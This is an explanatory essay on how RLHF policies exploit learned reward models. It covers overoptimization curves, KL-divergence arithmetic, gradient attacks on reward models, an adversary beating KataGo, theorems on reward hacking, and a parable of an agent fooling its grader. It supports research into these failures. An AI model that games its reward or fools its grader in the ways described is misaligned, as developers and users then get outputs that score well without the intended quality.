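# How policy optimization exploits learned reward models in practice

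## How is a model trained against a learned reward, and what would worst-case search look like?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. Developers first ask people which of two outputs they prefer. They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to problems that are hard to specify. For example, most people can pick the more helpful of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness.

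RLHF is now one of several stages in preparing a model for use. Developers also train models to imitate good answers and run reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning always needs a grader, which is anything that scores outputs for training, such as a reward model, a test suite, another language model, or a person. A reward model is an imperfect grader because it learns human preferences from a limited sample of choices. Some researchers therefore think of training as an adversary that searches for the grader's worst mistakes. Judging that idea requires comparing what training does at each step with what an actual search for the worst mistake would do.

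### From comparisons to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for language models. The team at OpenAI began with a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts. A policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, and this starting model is the base policy, the policy before optimization against the reward model begins. Hired labellers read a post and chose the better of two candidate summaries, and the team released 64,832 such comparisons. To build the reward model, the team copied the summarizing network and added an output layer that produces a single number for each post and summary.

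The numbers come from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired contests. It gives each output a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers output A to output B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead gives it an 88% chance. The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the labeller's actual choice. If A leads by 2 and the labeller picked A, the loss is 0.13. If the labeller picked B, the loss is 2.13, and training narrows A's lead. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, conclude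 that comparisons can teach a model only differences in reward.

Comparisons also don't record the reason for a choice. Liu and colleagues give a real pair from a public dataset in which someone asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was true as of its last update, and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was up to date, longer and more cautious. This pair alone doesn't show which of those properties led to the preference. If the data contain too few other pairs that separate them, the reward model may learn to reward length.

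In the summarization work, the reward model with 6.7 billion parameters was good at catching errors of meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. But when labellers improved a summary with small edits that also shortened it, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for a separate group of people. The loss has no term for kinds of text that labellers never compared, so the reward model's scores for such text depend on how the network extrapolates.

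### Sampling, scoring, updating

Developers freeze the trained reward model and start a loop. The policy generates outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm raises the probability of tokens in outputs that scored better than expected and lowers it for tokens in outputs that scored worse. The loop repeats with the updated policy. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. They also subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, which grows as the policy moves away from the base policy.

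Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written reference 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. The trained models had also learned to write longer summaries, and controlling for length reduced the preference by about 5 points. The reward model overvalued length and the policy had shifted accordingly, but most of the gain was real. When the same group used a lighter penalty and optimized further, people liked the summaries less.

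Studying that kind of failure requires distinguishing two rewards. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which training pushes up, and the gold reward is the standard the proxy is meant to track. Human judgement is the obvious gold standard, but it is expensive to collect in bulk, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large reward model instead. This 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. Gao and colleagues trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and could then compute both scores for any output at almost no cost. They acknowledge that this setup cannot measure errors in the gold model itself.

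### Three ways to push on a score

Developers can optimize against a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n, they draw n outputs from the base policy and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues give results for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the answer selected by a small proxy model was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred draws, it was a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the selected answer was a pothole, and the gold score was back up at 0.55. Results for one question are noisy, and only averages over many questions show a clean trend, but the tornado answer illustrates an exploit, which is an output, or type of output, that earns a high proxy reward without the quality the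 reward was meant to measure.

How far has such a procedure moved from the base policy? The usual yardstick is KL divergence. For each output that the new policy produces, take the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the new policy and its probability under the base policy, then average over the new policy's outputs. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n there is a neat formula:

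KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If the base policy's outputs are ranked by proxy score on a scale u from 0 to 1, a single draw is uniformly distributed on that scale, and the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws gives the KL divergence from the base policy, ln n − (n−1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula is an upper bound. If the base policy has only two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n. For long answers, where every individual text is very improbable, the formula is close to exact.

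Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any given output by at most n, however the reward model scores the outputs. Gao and colleagues describe it as searching "very locally" around the initial policy.

Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. If each update makes a rare habit 10% more likely, 97 updates make it about ten thousand times more common. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. However, reinforcement learning can directly strengthen only the outputs it samples. An output that never appears in a batch gets no score, so its probability changes only as a side effect of updates to similar outputs.

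Those side effects let a policy move far from where it started. If slightly longer answers score higher, the policy shifts toward them, and its next batch contains answers longer than almost any the base policy would have written. Some of these score higher still, so the policy shifts again. Repeating this can lead to outputs too unlikely to ever sample from the base policy in practice, provided each intermediate step also raises the score. A high-scoring output surrounded only by low-scoring text can't be reached this way.

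Gradient search over input tokens doesn't need the base policy. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) applied it to process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning rather than only the final answer. They started with solutions to competition problems that contained faulty reasoning, so any high score would be an error. To these they added up to 100 extra positions, initially filled with adjustable numerical vectors instead of words. Because the reward model is differentiable, they could repeatedly compute which small change to the vectors would raise the score and then make that change. Another term in the objective then pushed each position toward a single real token.

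Searching for token strings using the grader's internal weights is about as close as current practice gets to worst-case search, which means looking for the input on which the grader errs most, however unlikely the base policy is to produce it. Reinforcement learning needs only the grader's scores. The strings this search finds may not look like natural text. The search is also local, so the worst error it finds is only a lower bound on the grader's worst error.

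Reinforcement learning can also be used for worst-case search. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained a policy to write responses that one target reward model scored highly but that were out of distribution, as indicated by high uncertainty among reward models. The algorithm was ordinary reinforcement learning with a different objective. Ordinary training rewards a high score, which a policy can get by writing a good answer, while adversarial training rewards the gap between the score and the quality.

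### What an exploit costs

KL divergence gives a rough common scale for comparing these optimizers. If a policy ends up always producing one output whose base probability was p, the ratio in the definition is always 1/p, so the KL divergence is ln(1/p) nats. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post, gives the same rule for sampling from the base policy until an output lands in a given set, where the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the set's base probability. The post also reports that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach the same KL divergence.

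The table applies the rule to three cases. Its last two columns give upper bounds, calculated from the definitions, on how often each kind of output could appear after best-of-1,000 sampling and after any optimization that stops at 10 nats.

| Output or type of output | Base probability | Cost of producing it every time | Ceiling under best-of-1,000 | Ceiling at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon habit | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 nats | about 10% of answers | every answer |
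| Very rare habit | 1 in a billion | 20.7 nats | 1 answer in a million | about half of answers |
| Exact string of 100 tokens, each with probability 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10^500 | about 1,150 nats | effectively never | fewer than 1 answer in 100 |

The string in the last row represents the kind of string a gradient search can return. Producing it reliably would take more than a hundred times the KL divergence that those reinforcement learning runs had reached when quality began to drop. Even if a policy could use any of a billion billion such strings, all equally effective and equally improbable, the required divergence would fall by only 41 nats.

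The same arithmetic explains why exploits that come out of training tend to be general habits. Always reciting a fixed text, even an ordinary one, moves the policy far from the base policy. If the base policy gave each token of a bland 100-token answer a probability of one half, always repeating that answer verbatim would add 69 nats of KL divergence. Writing longer or more confident answers adds very little, because the base policy already does so some of the time and there are many ways to do it.

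The ceilings in the table show what a KL budget permits, and training may come nowhere near them. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and they warn against comparing the two methods by KL divergence, since a policy can drift in ways that affect neither reward. Training can also go past ten nats, where quality began to fall in one set of experiments, because nothing in the algorithm stops it there. With enough updates, a policy can learn to produce outputs that were very improbable at first, but whether it does depends on whether a path of rising scores leads to them.

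### Three claims

The argument that every learned reward will be broken combines claims that need different evidence. The weakest claim is that reward models have errors. Stiennon and colleagues' length test shows this for their model, and hardly anyone disputes it in general.

A stronger claim is that training leads the policy to produce outputs that score well because of some of those errors. Supporting this claim requires evidence that the proxy and gold rewards diverge during optimization, or that the trained policy uses a specific exploit that its base policy rarely used.

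The strongest claim is that training finds the reward model's worst errors, as a worst-case search would. Establishing this would require evidence that policies reach the same flaws that direct attacks on the reward model uncover, or equally severe ones, even when the base policy gave the outputs that exploit them almost no probability. A falling gold reward or a list of the policy's bad habits would not be enough.

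## Why do some researchers expect every learned reward to be broken?

Researchers who expect training to find a reward model's worst errors mostly reason from what optimization does in general. Their arguments differ in detail but share a skeleton:

1. Every learned reward scores some outputs far higher than they deserve.
2. Optimization favours outputs with high scores, whether those outputs are good or the reward model is wrong about them.
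3. Stronger optimization covers more of the possible outputs, so it reaches larger errors.
4. Nobody knows how to train a reward model without such errors, and patching the known ones leaves the rest.

With enough optimization, then, the policy will earn very high scores for bad outputs, whichever reward model the developers chose.

Few people dispute the first two premises. The argument depends mostly on the third, which is less certain because an optimizer can raise a score quickly while covering only a small part of the possible outputs. Reinforcement learning does this by building on the outputs it samples. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "optimization" to mean different things, such as picking the best of many candidates, an agent searching for plans, a training algorithm, or a perfect maximizer.

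### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the second premise the optimizer's curse. When someone estimates the value of several options with some error and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, even if the estimates as a group are unbiased. This happens because an upward error makes an option more likely to be picked. The expected overestimate grows with the number of options.

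A reward model's score for an output can be written as U = V + D, where V is the output's real quality and D is the error. If V and D are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the average is error. If the error instead has ten times the variance of quality, an output that scores 11 points above average is on average 1 point better than average, and the other 10 points are error.

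Even in that second case, picking the highest-scoring output is still better than picking one at random. The curse inflates the estimate without breaking the reward. For quality to fall as selection gets stronger, the reward must misjudge some outputs much more badly than others. The table shows an invented example, with quality measured in standard deviations above the average output. In the middle column, error and quality have the same spread for every output. In the last column, one output in a thousand belongs to a strange type with ordinary quality but errors ten times as widely spread.

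| Draws to choose from | Expected quality of the top scorer, even errors | Expected quality of the top scorer, one strange output in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The strange outputs rarely appear in ten draws, but ten thousand draws contain about ten of them, and one of those nearly always gets the top score. Anyone who tested the reward model only with small numbers of draws would have found nothing wrong with it.

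In this example, quality falls back only to roughly average, because the strange outputs are of ordinary quality. The optimized policy ends up worse than the base policy only if the outputs the reward model overrates most are also worse than average. That is easy to believe of gibberish but less obvious for answers that are merely long.

On AI safety forums, people often make the same argument using Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They claim that proxies that look roughly fine at first will break down under heavy optimization, and that training powerful AI will involve very heavy optimization. Their usual examples include the failures of central planning in the Soviet Union. One forum critic objected that in such cases people were gaming the targets on purpose. The critic could not see who or what would do this inside a trained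 system.

### Agents that aim at the grade

One reason is that the agent itself might break the reward. In 2022, alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, described an agent made up of an actor that proposes plans and a grader that evaluates them. Suppose the developers want diamonds and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the actor aims only for a high grade, it has no reason to prefer a plan that makes diamonds over one that fools the grader, and it will choose the plan that fools the grader if that plan gets a higher grade.

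In their parable, a mother has a son who misbehaves at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first the two versions of the boy act alike. As the second boy gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so his model of her gives slightly inflated scores to time spent near the teacher, and he drifts towards the gym. When he is cleverer still, he works out a meaningless performance, with chalk scribbles and a tilted head, that his model of her would score at ten million points, when a good day usually scores eight or nine. The first boy could work this out too, but he would have no use for it because it involves no hard work.

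On this view, even a grader for planting flowers would have the same problem, so the difficulty doesn't come from the complexity of human values. One of the researchers gave about a 95% chance that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

They also limited the argument to how a trained agent makes its decisions. They explicitly excluded the use of a grader to train a network, which they did not object to. When people reward an agent for touching a diamond, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation led to the touch. The resulting agent might pursue diamonds, or shiny objects, and nothing in the procedure forces it to pursue the reward. Applying their argument to RLHF therefore requires an extra premise, that training on a reward model's scores produces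 a policy that represents those scores and aims at them. This is an empirical question, and there is now some evidence on it from more capable models.

A forum exchange illustrates the disagreement. It imagines an agent that has learned to value diamonds but can't tell them from a certain fake that is much easier to make in bulk. One participant argued that the agent's planner looks for whatever gets the highest value, so a good enough planner will discover the fakes and fill warehouses with them. The other replied that the agent could exploit such errors in its values but need not. In this view, training rewarded the agent for finding diamonds, so it learned habits of thought that lead it to study geology or visit jewellers. It didn't learn to search for loopholes in its own concept of a diamond, because training never rewarded that. It would use its planner for particular goals, such as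 finding a route somewhere, rather than to maximize the output of its value function.

The two agreed that an agent is optimizing against its value network if it explicitly searches over possible futures and takes the one the network rates highest. Best-of-n sampling resembles this design because the reward model's score decides which output the user sees. A policy trained with reinforcement learning and then deployed without its reward model does not resemble it, because nothing computes a score while the policy writes.

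The reply is incomplete, though, because its defender accepted that the agent would take a fake if it came across one. During training, a policy does come across mistakes that score highly, and the algorithm then makes them more likely. The reply therefore counts against a deliberate search for the worst flaw, but it doesn't settle how many flaws a policy will find by chance.

### A helper that can be fooled

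*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that all current machine-learning systems are exploitable by default, and that many plans for making a powerful AI system safe rely on a helper system, such as a reward model, to train or check the main one. If the helper's output is the training signal, the training objective rewards exploiting the helper. This argument needs no assumption about what the trained model aims at.

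The essay rates five approaches on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. FAR.AI calls the ratings subjective.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people judge work that is hard to judge) | Medium | High | High |
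| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification (an imitation-trained model consults copies of itself) | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings depend mostly on incentive. Imitation learning gets the same "medium" for ability as RLHF, but a model trained to match demonstrations has little to gain from fooling anything.

The essay first supports its claim about exploitability with image classifiers, which researchers had by then spent nearly a decade trying to defend. One of the best defences guaranteed correct answers on 77.8% of test images when an attacker could alter the pixels by a tiny amount. When the changes could be three times as large, still invisible to people, the guarantee covered only 54.6% of images, less than the 62% that a 2012 classifier got right on unaltered images.

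FAR.AI's more striking evidence comes from KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. Researchers at FAR.AI and elsewhere trained an adversary, a second network, to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The researchers had chosen Go because they expected it to be a hard case, since Go programs are built to withstand an opponent and KataGo also searches through possible continuations before it moves. Search did help a little. An early adversary beat KataGo 99% of the time when KataGo played without search, but lost once KataGo examined just 32 positions per move. A later adversary won 76% of games against KataGo searching 10 million positions per move, when about 2,000 already makes the program strongly superhuman. The adversary needed about 0.3% of KataGo's training time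 to beat the original program decisively and about 6% to beat a version hardened against attack.

This is good evidence that weaknesses don't necessarily disappear once a system is better than people at its task. It also shows that ordinary training, with no direct search over inputs, can find a severe flaw with little compute. But the setup differs from RLHF in ways that favour the attacker. The adversary started from random weights, and nothing kept it close to sensible play. A language model in RLHF starts as a competent writer and can often raise its score by writing better answers, which may be easier for a while than exploiting flaws in the reward model. Beating a superhuman Go opponent by playing better was presumably harder than exploiting its flaw.

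The essay acknowledges that the "adversary" in practice may be a fairly stupid optimization process, and that a reward model's errors might be corrected if developers keep updating it with new human judgements. Critics on a forum pressed the second point. They argued that a reward model only has to be right about what the current policy writes until the next batch of human feedback arrives, not about every possible text. Poor robustness would then mean that more feedback is needed, and larger models seem to need less. One of the essay's defenders replied that the extra feedback might grow exponentially if people had to correct the flaws one by one, and that deliberate adversarial training, a more direct version of the same repair, had left models vulnerable. Neither side offered measurements of how much feedback would be enough.

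FAR.AI estimated only a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It counted the problem as solved if attackers could no longer cause a catastrophe in practice, even if many smaller exploits remained.

### What the theorems prove

Several groups have tried to prove results about optimization pressure instead of relying on intuition. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such policies exist, a change that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

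Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because switching to a fixed set of rooms with a higher proxy score never lowers the true score.

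That safety disappears if the robot may also act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half of the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but their true scores are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy reward can be hacked, meaning that some change in policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Two different weighted sums almost always disagree about some small change in the policy, and that change is available when policies can vary continuously. The theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that you could adjust every probability in a policy a little and stay inside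 the set. On any such set, a proxy that never reverses the true ordering must either be constant or agree with the true reward about every comparison. The theorem still applies if you consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets contain open sets too. It also applies to language models, because they assign some probability to every token. If the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy does exist, but the proof gives no reason to think that a reward model trained on comparisons would be one.

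*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the result from mistaken rewards to mistaken models of how the world responds to actions. It replaces the weighted sums with a more general argument about slopes. At any policy, one direction of change most improves the true value, and one most improves the estimated value. If these directions differ, some small step raises one value and lowers the other. If they coincide everywhere, the two values must rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues' theorem follows as a special case. The paper also corrects their result for finite sets of policies, which fails when the policies all lie along a single line.

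A proof of this kind shows that the learned reward ranks at least one pair of policies wrongly. It doesn't show whether training would ever produce either policy, how much worse the preferred one is, or whether training would move from one to the other. The definition of hackability also counts mistakes that hardly matter, such as good behaviour that the proxy overlooks. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, even if its reward would wrongly mark that down. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Yet they also conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", which doesn't follow from the theorem alone. They argue that nobody understands the path of deep reinforcement learning well enough to rely on it, which is a reasonable ground for caution but not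 evidence that training will reach a bad policy.

Weaker definitions give more useful answers. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts something as reward hacking only if optimizing the proxy leaves the policy with a lower true reward than the base policy had, which is much closer to what developers worry about. The 2026 paper, for its part, asks when two models can reverse the order of two policies by more than a margin ε on both sides. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and a world model whose predictions differ from reality by at most δ (measured as total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities the two give any event), reversals that large are impossible up to a planning horizon of

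H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the horizon is 11 steps. A similar bound follows in one line of algebra for a reward model that scores single outputs. If no output's score is wrong by more than η, then one policy can't beat another by more than η on the learned reward and also lose to it by more than η on the true reward. This guarantee depends on the largest error on any output, and a low average error on the outputs that people happened to compare doesn't limit the largest error.

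*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes a much stronger optimizer. The agent knows its environment exactly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, which depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brought them about. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it drops below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is a robot controlled by an untrained random network, which falls over and is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is an extremely capable robot that maximizes a random goal and rearranges the world into something nobody wants.

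How much would designers have to tell such an agent about their preferences to keep it above the threshold? The theorem sets a minimum:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × KL(V, ε)

Here V is the safety threshold, ε is close to the value that comes from perfectly pursuing a random goal, and KL is the divergence between the flips of two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε. The quantity p is the greatest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over environments. If p is tiny, describing one good outcome isn't enough, because the agent probably can't reach it. Designers need something like a contingency plan with 1/p good outcomes.

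For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which is hopeless. The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. With V = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p at one in a billion, the formula gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. That is far more than the 64,832 comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues could supply, since each choice between two summaries carries at most one bit. But reward models also start from language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which contains much about what people value. The requirement becomes prohibitive mainly because of the factor 1/p. Cutting p a thousandfold makes the total a thousand times larger, while lowering ε from 0.01 to 10^-100 raises it to only about 20 gigabytes, because the rarity of acceptable outcomes enters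 through a logarithm. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups, which is still far from how trained networks behave.

The same paper contains a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. If a KL penalty holds the agent near a harmless starting distribution, then for any amount of preference information, however small, some combination of proxy and optimization strength leaves things better than before. This is also an existence proof, so it doesn't establish that a given reward model is such a proxy. Marklund and colleagues leave to future work the question of when it is safe to train a system, stop early and deploy it with fixed weights, which is how developers mostly use reward models today.

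### What an experiment should find

If real reward models are subject to the optimizer's curse with uneven errors, the gold reward should rise, level off and then fall as optimization continues. Best-of-n sampling should show the same pattern as reinforcement learning, given enough samples. If the gold reward instead kept rising slowly, that would suggest the errors are spread evenly over the outputs the policy can reach.

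Some researchers argue that a model that treats the score as its goal will look for flaws in the grader and get better at finding them as it becomes more capable. This argument makes no prediction about an ordinary training curve, and gold reward can fall by accident, without the model looking for flaws. Testing the argument therefore means studying how models reason and behave when they have information about their grader.

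FAR.AI's version leads to the most testable predictions. Direct attacks should succeed against any reward model with modest effort. Policies trained on a learned reward should learn exploits that models trained only by imitation don't, and the problem should persist as reward models improve. If training works like a capable attacker, the flaws that policies exploit should also resemble the ones that direct attacks uncover, or be about as severe.

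No training run could refute the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, because even if the gold reward never falls during a run, the learned reward may still rank some other pair of policies in the wrong order. The theory of Marklund and colleagues does predict that moderate optimization raises the gold reward and extreme optimization leaves it below its starting value. A run that ends well may only have stopped early, so the informative measurement is where the gold reward starts to fall and how far that point moves when the reward model is trained on more preference data.

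## What do the measured curves of overoptimization show?

Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Researchers had often observed it, but nobody had measured it carefully until Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of human labellers. Later work still builds on their curves.

The rest of their setup came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions through RLHF. The policies were GPT-3 models already trained to imitate human demonstrations, and the prompts were varied instructions. The researchers labeled the output with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, however small the difference. They trained each proxy model on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept 10,000 for validation. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n,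 and recorded the proxy and gold rewards throughout. They left out the KL penalty, which had widened the gap between the two rewards in their tests.

Gold reward was measured in standard deviations of the gold model's scores, with the base policy's average score set to zero. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means that the policy's outputs score, on average, half a standard deviation higher than the base policy's.

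### Two formulas for the gold reward

With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fit each curve well with a short formula that has two coefficients, α and β. The formulas are functions of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so its square root is the more natural measure of how far a policy has moved.

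Best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly speaking, α sets how fast the policy improves at first and β sets how fast further optimization eats into the gain.

The researchers chose these formulas by trying different functional forms on their own data, so a good fit to that data alone would be weak evidence. For best-of-n, they also tested a prediction. They chose the formula using data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula accurately predicted the new part of the curve.

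The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. It implies an infinitely steep improvement at the start, which can't be right. The alternatives the researchers tried either extrapolated worse or needed a third coefficient. In a forum post about the paper, Gao and colleagues said they suspected there were deeper theoretical reasons for the formulas but had no derivation.

They also found no good formula for the proxy reward. It grew roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fitted it poorly. This matters in practice because developers can see the proxy reward on every output, while the gold reward, which does follow a simple formula, is impractical to measure.

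### Where the peak lies

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward curve at distance d is α − 2βd, so the best stopping point is d = α/(2β), where the slope is zero and the gold reward is α²/(4β). The gold reward falls back to the base policy's level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is α − β − β ln d, so the reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β). For any α and β, this is about 2.7 times the value of d at the peak and about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

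The table shows an example with invented coefficients, α = 0.6 and β = 0.12 for best-of-n, and α = 0.45 and β = 0.18 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | Draws needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 6.25 | about 1,400 | 0.75 (peak) | 0.71 |
| 20 | about 1.3 billion | 0.28 | 0.81 (peak) |
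| 25 | about 200 billion | 0 | 0.80 |
| 148 | out of reach | out of reach | 0 |

In this example, losing the whole gain with best-of-n would take 200 billion draws per prompt, so nobody would do it by accident. Reinforcement learning can lose it much more easily. In Gao and colleagues' runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If that held throughout training, a developer who trained for 2.7 times the ideal number of steps would end up with a policy no better than the initial one.

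### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delayed the decline. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and only β shrank as the proxies grew. A small change in β matters a lot because the peak's location depends exponentially on 1/β. In the invented example, cutting β from 0.18 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 55 and raises the best gold reward from 0.81 to 1.11.

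More preference data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat guessing. Assigning a 50% chance to every comparison gives a loss of 0.693, and reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons for one pass had an average validation loss of 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not improve the gold reward after optimization, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655. Above the threshold, every reward model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues had expected larger models to need less data to pass the threshold, but they didn't see this. Because the result contradicted others inside OpenAI, they thought it might be specific to their setup.

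The researchers also asked whether validation loss predicts how robust a reward model is to optimization. If it did, developers could judge a proxy before training against it. Reward models with the same loss tended to produce similar gold rewards under best-of-1,000, whether they reached that loss through model size or amount of data, but the researchers called this evidence weak.

Policy size made the least difference. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less, but the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The larger policy also moved less far from its base policy in the same number of steps. This result bears most on the idea of training as an adversary, because one might expect a larger policy, as a more capable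 optimizer, to find the reward model's flaws sooner.

One proposed explanation treats RLHF as a kind of Bayesian updating, with the base policy as the prior and the reward model as the source of evidence. A larger policy has a better prior because it imitates human demonstrations more accurately, but it gets the same evidence and makes the same mistakes with it. The experiment tested only two policy sizes, both small by later standards, so it can't show whether this holds for much more capable policies.

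### Why the gold reward falls

A falling curve has several possible causes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when people optimize for it. The table gives examples of them for reward models.

| Kind of failure | How the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also means choosing lucky errors | Of two equally good answers, the one the reward model happens to overrate wins |
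| Extremal | Optimization leads to cases unlike the ones in which the measure worked | Longer answers were better in the training comparisons, but the policy now writes far longer ones than anybody compared |
| Causal | Changing something that goes along with quality doesn't change quality | Informative answers tend to be longer, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative |
| Adversarial | An agent with other goals manipulates the measure | A policy works out how its grader can be fooled and writes accordingly |

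Manheim and Garrabrant's examples mostly come from outside machine learning. Wind gauges may read too low above the speed they were designed for, so a rule learned in moderate winds fails in a storm. A teacher can raise students' marks by altering them, without the students learning more. When the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, people supposedly bred cobras to collect it.

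The shape of the curve rules out the simplest of these explanations, the optimizer's curse with normally distributed errors that are independent of quality. If quality and error both average zero, the average gold score of outputs with proxy score s is

s × (variance of gold) / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means a higher gold score on average. Gao and colleagues proved nearly the same result for noise that stays within narrow bounds. But their gold reward fell, so either the errors had a different distribution or something other than regressional failure caused the drop.

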